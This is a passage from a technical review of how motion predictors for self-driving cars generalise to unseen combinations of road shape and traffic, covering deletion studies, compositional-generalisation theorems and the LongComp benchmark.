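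Deleting them changed the error on each example by an average of 25% to 38% of the original minADE, depending on the model. For one model, MultiPath++, minADE rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, although the average size of the change, up or down, was 0.141 metres. The net rise was small because the error fell in about 43% of the examples, offsetting most of the increases in the others. In most examples the error changed little, but in a few it changed by more than a metre, and in some by as much as 8 metres.

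Roelofs and colleagues suggest that the models infer where the road is from the other road users, even though they have a detailed map. When the researchers deleted irrelevant road users, some predictions broke the rules of the road in ways that the map should have prevented. Another possible explanation they give, a more ordinary one, is that nearly empty scenes are rare in the training data. Their results fit both explanations. Deleting only as many irrelevant road users as there were relevant ones changed the error by 0.051 metres on average across the models, compared with 0.131 metres when they deleted all the irrelevant ones.

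Carrasco Limeros, Majchrowska and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Explainable Motion Prediction using Heterogeneous Graph Representations*, hid lanes as well as road users in nuScenes, another public dataset of recorded traffic. Hiding all the lanes raised their predictor's minADE over five candidates from 1.27 to 2.72 metres, while hiding all the other road users raised it only to 1.38 metres, so this predictor used the lanes. But in one scene, when they hid only the lanes along the car's true path, the car slowed sharply in most of the predictions and seemed to follow the vehicle in front. They also found that the model gave a lot of weight to vehicles and pedestrians that took no part in the traffic and only marked the edge of the road. They suggest this happened because the model's map contained only the centre lines of the lanes. Evidence from a few selected scenes is weak, but it fits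 the idea that a predictor can use a vehicle in front as a substitute for the road.

The closest parallel to VectorNet's failure on LK drives comes from models that control a car. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested one model that imitates human drivers and one that learned by trial and error in simulation. They removed random shares of the other vehicles from 10,000 scenes. When all the other vehicles were gone, both models left the road more often and made less progress towards their goals, even though an empty road should be easier to drive on. Jeon and colleagues conclude that the models partly relied on other vehicles spuriously, probably because the Waymo data consist mostly of scenes with many vehicles. Performance dropped less for models trained on more data. Jeon and colleagues also warn that finding a lead vehicle and following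 it at a safe distance works in most scenes but fails badly in the rare ones where following is unsafe.

Jeon and colleagues also edited the list of numbers that each neural network uses to represent a nearby vehicle, so that the vehicle appeared to be heading somewhere else. The plan they decoded from the network for the ego vehicle changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitating model and in 37 of 58 for the one that learned by trial and error. So other vehicles affect these models' plans in sensible ways at least some of the time, even though the same models drive worse when there are no other vehicles.

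In the most recent study of predictors, *Super Agents and Confounders*, Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each road user helps or harms a prediction. They added road users to the scene in many different orders and averaged the change in the score from adding each one. For the predictor QEANet on nuScenes, the minADE over ten candidates was 1.116 metres with no other road users, 1.053 metres with all of them, and 0.961 metres with only the helpful ones. The last figure somewhat overstates the benefit, because they used the true path to pick out the helpful road users, and some of those will have helped by luck. For another predictor, MTR, on the Waymo data, leaving out the harmful road users made almost no difference.

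Jost and colleagues also repeated the deletion test with Roelofs and colleagues' labels. Removing the irrelevant road users changed the error by 12.7% for MTR and 17.0% for a similar model called EDA. These models are less sensitive to irrelevant road users than the ones from 2022, but are still affected considerably. Adding a component that limits how much information about other road users reaches the prediction reduced the changes in error to 11.6% for MTR and 14.8% for EDA.

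They then trained QEANet five times on the same data with different random seeds. The road users identified as helpful differed between the five models almost as much as random selections would, although each model gave consistent results when run again. The component that limits information did not make separately trained copies of MTR any more consistent with one another. If VectorNet behaves similarly, retraining it on the same ACC and LK drives could produce a different wrong rule each time. One trained model might predict that the car will go straight on at every bend, and another that it will take the bend but fail to brake.

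## When separate training data can be enough in theory

Whether a training set has enough variance depends on the model as well as on the drives. ACC and LK drives can't rule out the switching rule, which predicts a straight path whenever there is a lead vehicle. But drives that rule it out are unnecessary if the model can't represent the rule. If the model's design forces it to predict the path from the road and the speed from the lead vehicle, separate drives could be enough.

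Some restriction of this kind is unavoidable. *A General Theory for Compositional Generalization* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) considers every possible rule by which two factors could combine. It compares learning methods that fit the training data perfectly and choose from equally many functions. Averaged over all these rules, every such method has the same chance of learning the right one. A method that does well in our world, where drivers steer by the road, would do badly in an imaginary one where drivers with a car ahead go straight on at bends. ACC and LK drives look the same in both worlds, so the information that distinguishes them has to come from the model.

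Experiments with image generators also show that generalization depends on more than the training data. In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025) trained several models on some combinations of three two-valued properties and withheld the other combinations. For faces, the properties were gender, hair colour and smile. Models trained to predict continuous values produced the withheld combinations much more reliably than a model that picks from a fixed set of discrete codes, although all of them had trained on the same combinations. VectorNet failed even though it also predicts continuous values (displacements).

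### Component functions and a composition function

Wiedemer and colleagues worked out conditions under which success on new combinations is guaranteed. They describe the process behind the data in two steps. *Component functions* turn each factor into an intermediate result, and a *composition function* combines the results. In their pictures of two shapes, each component function draws one shape on its own canvas, and the composition function lays one canvas over the other. For two factors,

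$$f(z_1, z_2) = C\big(\varphi_1(z_1),\, \varphi_2(z_2)\big)$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the factors (each can be a list of several numbers), $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ are the component functions and $C$ is the composition function. We can write any function in this form by leaving all the work to $C$, so the form alone tells us nothing. It becomes useful when we know $C$.

The easiest case is addition, $f = \varphi_1(z_1) + \varphi_2(z_2)$. Suppose that in every training picture at least one shape has its base form. From the pictures where only shape 1 varies, we can learn how each change to shape 1 alters the picture, and we can do the same for shape 2. Since the two parts add up, a change to one shape has the same effect whatever the other shape looks like. We can therefore add both effects to the base picture to get a picture in which both shapes differ from their base forms.

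The training data have to meet two conditions. One is *compositional support*, which means that every value of each factor in the test also occurs somewhere in training, though not necessarily in the same combination. This excludes test cases that need interpolation or extrapolation.

*Sufficient support* means that the training examples reveal each component completely. This is easy to achieve when the components are simply added, but harder when one shape can cover the other. If the two shapes are always in nearly the same place, part of the back shape may never be visible, however many pictures there are. Training needs several pictures with the same back shape and the front shape in different places, so that each pixel of the back shape is visible at least once. The formal version is a rank condition on the derivatives of $C$, which ensures that any change to a component would show up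 in the examples. Sufficient support therefore depends on the composition function as well as the dataset, because the same set of positions can be sufficient when the canvases are added but insufficient when one hides the other.

According to the theorem, a model that fits the training data perfectly is also correct on every new combination if:

- the model combines its components with the same composition function as the true process (its component functions can take any form);
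- the functions are smooth, and the composition function doesn't blow up small errors in the components without limit;
- the training data have compositional support and sufficient support;
- the model's components are correct for at least one training example.

The proof requires the last condition because it reconstructs how each component changes and then adds those changes to a known starting value. Wiedemer and colleagues suspect that a different proof could avoid this condition, since their models generalised without being given such a value.

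### The same pictures, enough for one model and not for another

To test the theorem, Wiedemer and colleagues compared two networks of about the same size, each trained on 100,000 pictures. One was a single network that drew the whole picture. The other had a separate drawing network for each shape and a fixed rule for laying one shape over the other.

The training pictures varied one factor at a time, except that the front shape had two base forms, because a single one would always have hidden the same part of the shape behind it.

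They measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect pictures and 0 for a model that always draws the average picture. A negative value is worse than that. The figures are averages over five training runs and cover the whole range of combinations:

| Training pictures | Undivided network | Composition built in |
|---|---|---|
| Random combinations | 0.931 | 0.957 |
| One shape varies at a time | **−0.500** | **0.951** |
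| One shape varies at a time, with a gap in the positions | not tested | 0.895 |
| Both shapes always fairly similar (diagonal) | not tested | 0.945 |
| Both shapes always very similar (narrow diagonal) | not tested | 0.589 |

The undivided network could draw all the combinations after training on a random sample of them, just as VectorNet could predict combined drives after training on some. When it trained on pictures in which only one shape varied at a time, it still scored 0.948 on new pictures of those kinds. Over the full range, it did worse than if it had drawn the average picture every time, while the other network's score hardly fell.

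In the bottom three rows, the conditions on the data change. With the gap, one shape never appeared in one range of horizontal positions, so compositional support was missing there. R² fell only a little, but a map of the errors showed that the network failed exactly in that range. An average over all combinations can hide such a failure.

In the diagonal datasets, the properties of the two shapes rose and fell together. Both datasets had compositional support, because every value of each shape's properties still occurred. But on the narrow diagonal, the shapes overlapped so much that part of the back one was never visible, so the support was no longer sufficient. The results also varied a lot between training runs (standard deviation 0.28).

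A model can succeed without meeting the conditions that guarantee success. When Wiedemer and colleagues gave each shape a transparency value, no dataset could have sufficient support as they define it, because transparent pixels have no effect on the picture. The model trained with transparency still scored 0.979, the best of all.

Wiedemer and colleagues built the overlay rule into the successful networks and gave them the true position, size, shape and colour of each object as input. VectorNet has a harder task because it has to find the relevant factors in a list of arrows and learn how they combine.

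### Path and speed as components

Wiedemer and colleagues don't discuss driving, so what follows is an application of their theorem and not one of their results. We can write the ego vehicle's position at time $t$ as

$$p(t) = \gamma(s(t))$$

Here $s(t)$ is the distance the vehicle has travelled by time $t$, and $\gamma$ is its path, which gives its position after a given distance. The road determines $\gamma$, while the lead vehicle and the starting speed determine $s$. The composition function returns the point on the path at the distance travelled.

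For example, a car that starts along the bend $y = 0.002x^2$ at 12 metres per second might cover 60 metres in 5 seconds, but only 50 metres if it is following a braking lead vehicle.

| Drive | Distance travelled | Final position (forward, sideways) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight road, no lead vehicle | 60 m | (60, 0) |
| ACC | 50 m | (50, 0) |
| LK | 60 m | (59.4, 7.1) |
| Combined | 50 m | (49.7, 4.9) |

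Together, the separate drives contain everything needed to predict the combined one. The ACC drive gives the distance, 50 metres, and the LK drive gives the point 50 metres along the bend, which the LK car passes after 4.2 seconds.

Compositional support holds if we describe the lead vehicle by its motion along the lane. The LK drives cover the same range of roads as the combined drives, and the ACC drives cover the same range of lead vehicle behaviour.

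Sufficient support mostly holds. On a straight road the forward position equals the distance travelled, so $s$ can be read completely from an ACC drive. An LK drive shows the path as far as the car travels in 5 seconds, which is 40 metres at 8 metres per second and 80 metres at 16. Predicting a combined drive that stays within this stretch requires no information beyond the separate drives. If the ego vehicle speeds up to close a large gap, it could end up beyond the path shown in the LK drives, and predicting its position would require extrapolation.

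The lookup itself meets the smoothness condition, since an error of one metre in distance moves the predicted position by at most one metre. The presence of a lead vehicle is harder to fit to the theorem, which deals with factors that vary continuously, because a vehicle is either there or not. Fu and colleagues handle training on single skills by adding a "null factor", an extra value that stands for the absence of a concept. Here that value would be "no lead vehicle", and the LK drives show that it results in constant speed. But the proof by Wiedemer and colleagues adds up small changes from a known starting point, and no series of small changes leads from an absent vehicle to a present one.

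We can give the model the car's known starting position. If the model measures both path and distance in metres from there, the path on a straight road must be $(s, 0)$.

The only condition VectorNet clearly doesn't meet is the one about the model, since nothing in its design forces it to look up a distance on a path. On this account, ACC and LK drives could be nearly sufficient for a predictor built on $\gamma(s(t))$ but not for VectorNet. The experiment is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it.

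The formula also assumes that the road does not affect speed, which is roughly true of the simulated controllers but not of human drivers.

### Whether a combination is new depends on the coordinates

In the combined drive above, suppose the lead vehicle ends 70 metres along the lane, 20 metres ahead of the ego vehicle. In forward and sideways coordinates it is at about (69.1, 9.6). On a straight road it would be at (70, 0). No training drive has a lead vehicle nearly 10 metres to the side, so in these coordinates the test lacks compositional support, and the predictor has to extrapolate.

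If we measure along the lane instead, the lead vehicle is at 70 metres in both drives. Its whole motion could have come from the ACC data, and only its pairing with a curved lane is new. The same test is therefore compositional in this description but partly an extrapolation in the other.

VectorNet receives forward and sideways coordinates and the lane's arrows, so it could in principle learn to measure the lead vehicle's distance along the lane. But the training data don't require it to, because in the ACC data that distance is nearly the same as the distance straight ahead, and the LK data have no lead vehicle. Some predictors convert positions to lane coordinates in advance, which uses known geometry to supply something the training data can't teach, without adding drives.

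Choosing good coordinates doesn't determine how the network uses them. Even with clean, separate inputs for road and traffic, it can learn to treat each pairing as a separate case.

### What a simple learner does with separate inputs

Lippl and Stachenfeld studied this question in *kernel models*, which predict the answer for a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. Very wide neural networks can behave much like kernel models. In their study, the inputs are combinations of categories, and the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share, which separates the factors about as cleanly as possible. For example, a red circle is as similar to a red square as to a blue circle.

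They prove that such a model's answer to a new combination is always a sum. It contains one value for each component, and one for each partial combination that occurred in training. They call this *conjunction-wise additivity*. With two components, the model's output on a training pair is

$$f = f_1(z_1) + f_2(z_2) + f_{12}(z_1, z_2)$$

The last term lets the model memorise any answer for a pair in the training data. It is absent for all other pairs, which leaves only $f_1(z_1) + f_2(z_2)$.

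Driving doesn't work by addition. In the example above, the best a sum can do is to start from the straight empty road and add the change from ACC and the change from LK. This gives

$$(50, 0) + (59.4, 7.1) - (60, 0) = (49.4, 7.1)$$

The true position is (49.7, 4.9). The predicted forward distance is nearly right, but the prediction is 2.2 metres too far to the side, because the lane shifts 7.1 metres sideways over 60 metres of travel and this car has gone only 50. So a purely additive predictor would make a noticeable error even if it had learned both parts perfectly. It would still do better than one that ignored the bend, which would be 4.9 metres off.

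#### The memorisation leak

Even when the correct answer is a sum, these models can get it wrong. In one of Lippl and Stachenfeld's tasks, each of two symbols has a hidden value from −4 to 4, and the model has to give the total. It trains on all pairs in which at least one symbol comes from a small set, such as the symbol for 0. That is one-factor-at-a-time data with 0 as the baseline. On new pairs, the model's answer is the true total multiplied by

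$$m = \frac{pS}{1 + (p-2)S}$$

In this formula, $p$ is the number of values in the small set, not the position $p(t)$ above. $S$ is the *salience* of each symbol, meaning how strongly the model's internal representation encodes that symbol on its own. The saliences of the two symbols and the pair add up to one, so the pair's salience is $1 - 2S$.

The formula is easier to understand in the form

$$m = \frac{pS}{pS + (1 - 2S)}$$

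A kernel model trained in the usual way finds the smallest weights that fit the data, which spreads its prediction across all the features that help. Some of the prediction comes from the weights for individual symbols and some from the weight for the pair. The pair's contribution is missing when the pair is new. Each symbol's weight helps fit $p$ training pairs, while each pair's weight helps fit only one, so a larger $p$ shifts more of the prediction to the symbols.

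With $S = 0.4$, the pair's salience is 0.2 and the results are:

| Values in the small set ($p$) | Training pairs, out of 81 | $m$ | Answer when the true total is 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 0.67 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 32 | 0.80 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 45 | 0.86 | 6.0 |

In all of these cases, the model has no error on its training pairs, but its answers on new pairs are too small. Repeating the same 17 pairs more often wouldn't change that. The value of $m$ reaches 1 only when the pair has no salience ($S = 0.5$).

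Extra layers can make this worse. Lippl and Stachenfeld calculated the saliences for networks with random weights and a common type of unit. They found that the full combination has all the salience in the limit of infinite depth, where the network is effectively a lookup table.

They also trained ordinary image-recognition networks on pairs of handwritten digits or small photographs. As the theory predicts, the answers on new pairs were proportional to the true totals but too small, and they improved as $p$ grew. They also improved when the two digits were further apart, which makes a convolutional network encode them more separately. The formula doesn't give exact figures for these networks, and the networks trained on one of the training sets did worse than they should have.

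A memorisation leak in VectorNet would make it bend its paths in the right direction but not far enough. This would fit the results on combined drives, where the model trained on ACC and LK drives had about half the error of the model that had never seen a bend. If all of this error came from paths that bent half as far as they should, $m$ would be 0.5, which for $p = 1$ corresponds to $S = 1/3$. This is an ordinary value, at which the pair is as salient as each component. But the experiment gives no value of $S$ for VectorNet, and other mistakes could produce the same average error.

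#### A task on which networks score below chance

Shortcut bias can do more damage than a leak. Lippl and Stachenfeld demonstrate this with a task whose three inputs are a context and two features. Each feature has six possible values, three of which indicate category A and three category B. The correct answer is the category indicated by feature 1 in context 1 and by feature 2 in context 2. In the hardest version, the training data omit every case where feature 1 indicates B and feature 2 indicates A.

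| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Correct answer in context 1 | Correct answer in context 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | A |
| A | B | A | B |
| B | B | B | B |
| B | A (never in training) | **B** | **A** |

In the first three rows, context 1 usually goes with A and context 2 usually goes with B. A model that answers from the context alone is right in four of the six training cases and can memorise the other two. In the bottom row the context rule is wrong both times, so a model that relies on it scores 0%, while guessing would score 50%.

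The kernel models got either all or none of the bottom row right, depending on how strongly they encoded the context alone compared with the pairing of context and feature. The image-recognition networks that Lippl and Stachenfeld trained on this task also scored below chance. The networks scored above chance when training included some of the missing feature combinations, so that the context predicted only 9/16 of the training answers.

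In the ACC and LK drives, the presence of a lead vehicle is like the context in this task. Every training drive with a lead vehicle follows a straight path, so a lead vehicle is a more reliable shortcut than the context, and a model that uses this shortcut has no exceptions to memorise.

### Theories with weaker assumptions

*Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) relaxes some of these requirements by adding *energies* instead of outputs. An energy is a number that measures how badly an input fits a description, and the sum of the energies of all the factors determines how likely the input is. The same combination of factors can therefore produce many different inputs, whereas a sum of outputs allows only one.

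Their example is a set of photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, each against a background of water or land. Training on three of the four combinations is enough to determine the fourth, provided the model also adds energies and fits the training distribution perfectly. The energy of the missing combination, a waterbird on land, equals the energy of a landbird on land, minus that of a landbird on water, plus that of a waterbird on water. They also show that it is impossible to go beyond the combinations that can be written this way.

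In the driving table from the first section, the three known cells would be ACC, LK and the empty straight road. ACC and LK alone would not be enough, because the empty road is the baseline needed to calculate the combined scenario by addition and subtraction. In the experiment, the nearly straight LK roads would have served as a rough baseline. If factors really combined like this, the 17 one-factor-at-a-time combinations in the earlier four-factor example would determine all 625. However, the result is about recognising categories and doesn't directly apply to predicting positions.

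In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) ask what a model must look like inside for training on separate data to succeed on combinations. One case they cover is one-factor-at-a-time data, which consists of a baseline and, for each factor, one example that differs from the baseline only in that factor. They train a linear classifier on the list of numbers that a fixed network produces for each input. They require the classifier to be right on every combination and to give the same probabilities whichever valid training set they use.

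With two-valued factors, a network can generalise to new combinations only if its list of numbers for each combination is a sum of one part per factor. Changing one factor must also shift these numbers at right angles to the shift from changing any other factor. Conversely, a network with this structure does generalise.

Existing image models have some of this structure. In the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, a sum of one part per factor explained about 40% to 60% of the variation, and the models with a better fit were more accurate on unseen combinations. Engineers could run a similar check on a motion predictor by taking the ego vehicle's feature in four matched drives (baseline, ACC only, LK only, and both combined) and comparing the feature from the combined drive with the ACC feature plus the LK feature minus the baseline feature. A mismatch wouldn't prove that the predictor fails, because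 the theorem covers classification with fixed networks, while VectorNet learns its features from the same drives and predicts positions.

#### Factors that interact

On a gentle bend, the sideways position is roughly $c\,s^2$, where $c$ describes how sharply the road bends and $s$ is the distance travelled. The two factors multiply, so their effects don't simply add. In *Interaction Asymmetry*, Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024) prove a theorem that allows some interaction of this type. It covers functions that consist of a separate part for each factor plus products of factors up to the second order, such as $c\,s$. The product $c\,s^2$ is third-order, one order beyond what they prove, though they conjecture that the method extends to higher orders.

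Their theorem also needs training data in which the factors vary together at least a little. Suppose the true output contains a term $k\,c\,b$, where $b$ measures how hard the lead vehicle brakes and $k$ is unknown. In ACC drives $c$ is zero, and in LK drives $b$ is zero, so the term is zero in every training drive and the data contain no information about $k$. Data from a small region that combines gentle bends with gentle braking would be enough to estimate $k$, and a model restricted to low-order products could then extrapolate to sharper bends and harder braking. With $\gamma(s(t))$ built in, the model doesn't have to learn the interaction.

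*Learning by Analogy* (2025) gives a condition that is easy to apply to traffic. It treats the data as the result of a chain of causes and considers each intermediate variable separately. A predictor can in theory generalize to a new combination if, for every variable, some training combination already covers the values of its direct causes. Different training combinations can cover different variables.

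In the simulation, the path depends directly only on the road, which LK drives cover. The speed depends directly only on the lead vehicle and the starting speed, which ACC drives cover. The combined scenario therefore meets the condition. If a human driver slows down for bends, the speed also depends directly on the road, so a single kind of training drive would have to cover the road and the lead vehicle together. Neither LK nor ACC drives do this.

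A network may not learn to handle a combination even when its training data makes this possible in theory. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) considers the same pattern in language models, where each of two requirements appears alone in training but the two never appear together. It concludes that success on the combination depends on whether training recovers an internal representation that works like the underlying modules.

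### Attention and imperfect fit

None of the theorems above fits VectorNet closely. VectorNet takes a varying number of objects and relates them by attention, while the theorems of Wiedemer and colleagues and of Lippl and Stachenfeld assume a fixed list of factors. Lippl and Stachenfeld leave variable-length inputs to future work.

Ahuja and Mansouri (2024), in *On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization*, prove generalization guarantees for limited-capacity versions of attention models and of simpler networks that pool information from a set of objects. The guarantees require sufficiently diverse training data, and models with fewer built-in restrictions need more diversity. Data in which two factors never vary together could easily lack the required diversity.

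Attention may also cause a problem because its weights add up to one, so a new object takes weight away from the others. If a scene contains three objects with equal scores, each gets a weight of 1/3, and adding a lead vehicle with the same score reduces this to 1/4. A network that had learned to steer by the lane on LK drives would therefore receive a weaker signal from the lane when another vehicle appeared, even if it had never learned to associate lead vehicles with straight roads. It could learn to compensate, but only from drives with both a lead vehicle and a bend.

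Wiedemer and colleagues also assume in their guarantees that the model fits its training data perfectly, and they leave the effect of small training errors to future work. VectorNet's predictions were still off by nearly half a metre on ACC and LK drives. So we can't conclude from the theorem that a model with the right design and a similar error on those drives would do as well on combined ones.

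*Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) gives an upper limit on how much performance a robot can lose when it carries out familiar subtasks in new combinations. One part of the limit measures how much a subtask's frequency changes between training and test, and another measures how much its pairing with other subtasks changes. If we treat road and traffic as the subtasks, the pairing changes as much as it can on curved roads, where training never includes a lead vehicle and the test always does. A low training error then guarantees nothing about the combined drives, but the limit doesn't imply that the model will fail on them either. The paper argues that once training covers every subtask, success depends mainly on how the model uses the structure of its instructions.

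## Unseen combinations in recorded traffic and in driving simulators

Winkelmann and colleagues generated their simulated drives, so they knew which had a bend and which had a lead vehicle. Recorded traffic has no such labels, and a driver may be slowing down for a bend, a lead vehicle and a traffic light all at once. Researchers who want to withhold a combination therefore first have to decide what the factors are, and few have tried to do this. Wang and colleagues note in their survey that most work on motion prediction is aimed at accuracy within one dataset or type of scenario, with little attention to situations outside it.

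The closest test on recorded traffic is the LongComp benchmark by Stoler and colleagues. It labels each road user's situation and the surrounding traffic, and withholds some pairs of these labels from training.

### Two labels for each road user

LongComp uses about 500,000 trajectories from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, with one second of past motion and eight seconds to predict.

A road user's *ego context* is its own situation, including its speed, acceleration, how sharply its path curves, its lane, the speed limit, and its distance to stop signs, crossings, traffic lights and speed bumps. "Ego" means the road user whose motion the model is predicting, which can be a vehicle, a cyclist or a pedestrian.

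The *social context* describes the moving road users within 50 metres. Stoler and colleagues sort them by position and direction, for example into vehicles ahead in line, behind, oncoming, or crossing from the left or right. For the nearest road user of each kind, they record how fast the gap is closing, where the two would come closest if both kept going straight, and how far apart in time they would arrive there. Both contexts use only the past second, so they contain no information about the motion the model has to predict.

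This gives 346 numbers for the ego context and 1,443 for the social context. An *autoencoder*, a network trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it, reduces each list to 16 numbers. A standard clustering method then sorts the compressed lists for each context into 11 groups, and each list's group is its label. Vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians have separate autoencoders. With 11 labels for each context, each type of road user has up to 121 pairs of ego and social contexts.

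### Which pairs stay out of training

Stoler and colleagues chose the pairs by difficulty so that the test would contain hard situations. They measured difficulty with a linear Kalman filter, a simple method that extends a road user's current motion. A context is difficult if the filter's forecasts for 2, 4 and 6 seconds ahead are far off on average.

In the open-world setting, they withheld the most difficult ego context and the most difficult social context entirely, then the next most difficult ones, until the test set was large enough. The closed-world setting started the same way, but they then returned half of each withheld context's pairs to training. For example, if a difficult ego context occurred with ten social contexts, the model trained on five of those pairs and was tested on the other five, where only the pairing was new.

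The predictor was a version of the Motion Transformer (MTR) with about 2.5 million parameters that returns six candidate futures. Besides minADE and minFDE, Stoler and colleagues report Brier-FDE, which adds a penalty of $(1-p)^2$ to the final error, where $p$ is the probability that the model assigned to the best candidate. All scores are averages over several difficulty classes, so that the many easy examples don't dominate the results.

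| Setting | Score | Pairs seen in training | Unseen pairs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-world | minADE | 2.11 m | 2.11 m | +0.2% |
| Closed-world | minFDE | 4.63 m | 4.99 m | +7.8% |
| Closed-world | Brier-FDE | 5.12 | 5.47 | +6.9% |
| Open-world | minADE | 1.97 m | 2.12 m | +7.8% |
| Open-world | minFDE | 4.33 m | 5.15 m | +19.0% |
| Open-world | Brier-FDE | 4.82 | 5.65 | +17.4% |

Averaged over the three scores, the error on unseen pairs is 5.0% higher in the closed-world setting and 14.7% higher in the open-world setting. These averages effectively count the final error twice, because Brier-FDE consists mostly of minFDE. Averaged over only minADE and minFDE, the increases would be 4.0% and 13.4%.

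In the closed-world setting, the average error over the eight seconds (ADE) hardly changed, while the final error rose by 36 centimetres. Stoler and colleagues attribute the difference to the near future being easier to predict. A study that reported only ADE would have missed the increase in final error.

The penalty for low confidence was also nearly the same everywhere, at 0.48 to 0.50, so the probability that MTR assigned to its best candidate did not indicate whether a pair was new.

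### How much of the gap comes from the pairing

Predictors may make larger errors on unseen pairs because those examples are harder to predict, even for a model trained on such pairs. Measured with the Kalman filter, the test sets in both settings are about 20% more difficult than the validation sets. Averaging over difficulty classes corrects for some of this, but two examples in the same class can still differ a lot. The filter also measures only how far a road user departs from simple motion. A car that brakes for an obvious red light and one that brakes for no visible reason can have the same difficulty score, although the first is much easier to predict from the map and the traffic.

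In the 2023 simulation, the model trained on combined drives settled this question, but LongComp has no model trained on the withheld pairs. Such a model might also have a final error of nearly 5 metres on those pairs, in which case the new pairing would not be the problem. If it instead did better on them than on the other pairs, the true effect would be larger than 7.8%.

Comparing the two settings partly avoids this problem, because their test sets are about equally difficult for the filter. Stoler and colleagues take the larger open-world gap as clear evidence that the choice of withheld pairs matters. However, the two settings also differ in the pairs that remain. The open-world gap in minFDE is 0.46 metres larger than the closed-world gap, but 0.30 metres of that comes from a lower error on the seen pairs and only 0.16 metres from a higher error on the unseen ones. Removing the most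 difficult contexts completely may have made the remaining seen pairs easier to predict.

The contexts also don't correspond to manoeuvres such as "following a lead vehicle" or "driving round a bend", and drives of both kinds may be spread over several clusters. The clusters overlap somewhat too, scoring between 0.31 and 0.50 on a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups and 0 means overlapping ones. We therefore can't tell whether the closed-world test withholds any drives like the combined scenario.

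Finally, the results come from one dataset and one predictor. Stoler and colleagues report no spread across training runs, so we can't tell whether a change of 7.8% is larger than the normal variation between runs.

### Why the gap is so much smaller than in the simulation

MTR's final error rose by less than 10% on unseen pairs, while VectorNet's error on combined drives was 4.69 metres, about nine times that of a model trained on them. The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain this gap, but no experiment has tested these differences one at a time, so how much each contributes is conjecture.

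One difference is the number of familiar pairings. In the closed-world setting, a withheld context still occurs with half of its partners. This makes it harder for a model to tie the context to any particular partner, as VectorNet could tie lead vehicles to straight roads. Lippl and Stachenfeld's formula for simple learners gives a similar result. With the salience of 0.4 used earlier, raising the number of familiar partners from one to five raises the model's answer on new pairs from 67% to 91% of the correct value. The formula describes adding up symbols, so it suggests only the direction of the effect for motion predictors.

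MTR also had much more data, with hundreds of thousands of trajectories compared to VectorNet's few thousand simulated drives. In recorded traffic, unlike in the simulation, more data also means more variety within each context, including examples close to a withheld pair.

LongComp also separates the factors less cleanly, because the shape of the road can affect the social context. On the bend $y = 0.002x^2$ from the earlier examples, a lead vehicle 45 metres ahead is about 4 metres to the side. LongComp counts a vehicle as in line only if it is at most 3.25 metres to the side. If it measures this sideways distance from the direction the following car is pointing, as its description suggests, the lead vehicle would count as driving parallel to that car. Following on a bend could then have a different social context from following on a straight road, and a combination that is new under one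 description might be familiar under another.

MTR also receives the road user's own past motion as input, which VectorNet did not. A car that has been turning for the last second will probably keep turning, regardless of the traffic around it.

Part of the contrast may come from the scoring, which counts only the best of MTR's six predictions, while VectorNet made only one. The same increase is also a smaller percentage of a larger error. Human drivers are hard to predict eight seconds ahead even in familiar situations, and an extra 36 centimetres is a small share of 4.63 metres, but it would have been most of VectorNet's average error on familiar drives.

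### Two additions to the predictor

Stoler and colleagues then tried to reduce the gap with two additions to MTR. Both act on the list of numbers that represents a road user, after the model processes the scene and before it produces trajectories.

The first is a set of small networks, or modules, arranged in three layers of twelve. A *gating network* takes the compressed ego and social contexts, 16 numbers each, and sets how much of each module's output passes to the next layer. If some modules learn to handle certain ego contexts and others certain social contexts, the gating network can mix them in a new way for a new pair. Stoler and colleagues adapted this idea from image recognition, where similar networks label new combinations of objects and attributes. They retrained the autoencoders on the training data alone to keep information about the test out of the model.

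The other addition is a *difficulty-prediction head*, a single layer that predicts how far off the Kalman filter will be after 2, 4 and 6 seconds. Its output isn't part of the forecast, but the extra task pushes the model to represent how far the road user will depart from simple motion. Stoler and colleagues hope this will help the model distinguish cautious from aggressive behaviour.

Together they add fewer than 100,000 parameters. The table gives the average change over the three scores, always compared with the original MTR on seen pairs:

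| Model | Closed-world, seen | Closed-world, unseen | Open-world, seen | Open-world, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 0% | +5.0% | 0% | +14.7% |
| With gating network only | −0.2% | +4.0% | +1.7% | +14.3% |
| With difficulty head only | −4.5% | **+2.4%** | +4.6% | +15.3% |
| With both | −4.0% | +2.8% | −1.2% | **+11.5%** |

In the closed-world setting, the difficulty head alone did slightly better than both additions together, and the gating network contributed little. This is surprising because only the gating network was designed to recombine familiar parts. In the open-world setting, the difficulty head alone made the model worse and the gating network alone barely helped on unseen pairs, but the two together gave the best result. Without repeated training runs, it's hard to say whether this pattern is real or due to chance.

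Stoler and colleagues say they reduced the gap from 5.0% to 2.8% and from 14.7% to 11.5%. Those figures compare the improved model's error on unseen pairs with the original model's error on seen pairs. If we use the improved model's error for both, the gap in the closed-world setting is 9.8%, with a final error of 4.41 metres on seen pairs and 4.84 metres on unseen ones. The original model's gap was 7.8%. The additions improved predictions for both kinds of pairs in this setting, but helped more with seen pairs. In the open-world setting, the gap calculated the same way fell from 19.0% to 17.1%.

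Lower error on unseen pairs is useful, but in the closed-world setting there is little evidence that it comes from better recombination. A larger or better-trained predictor might have produced the same improvement.

### When position errors hide collisions

An earlier split of the Waymo data shows another way average errors can mislead. *SafeShift* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2023) scored every scene for its relevance to safety, trained predictors on the lower-scoring scenes, and tested them on the top 20%.

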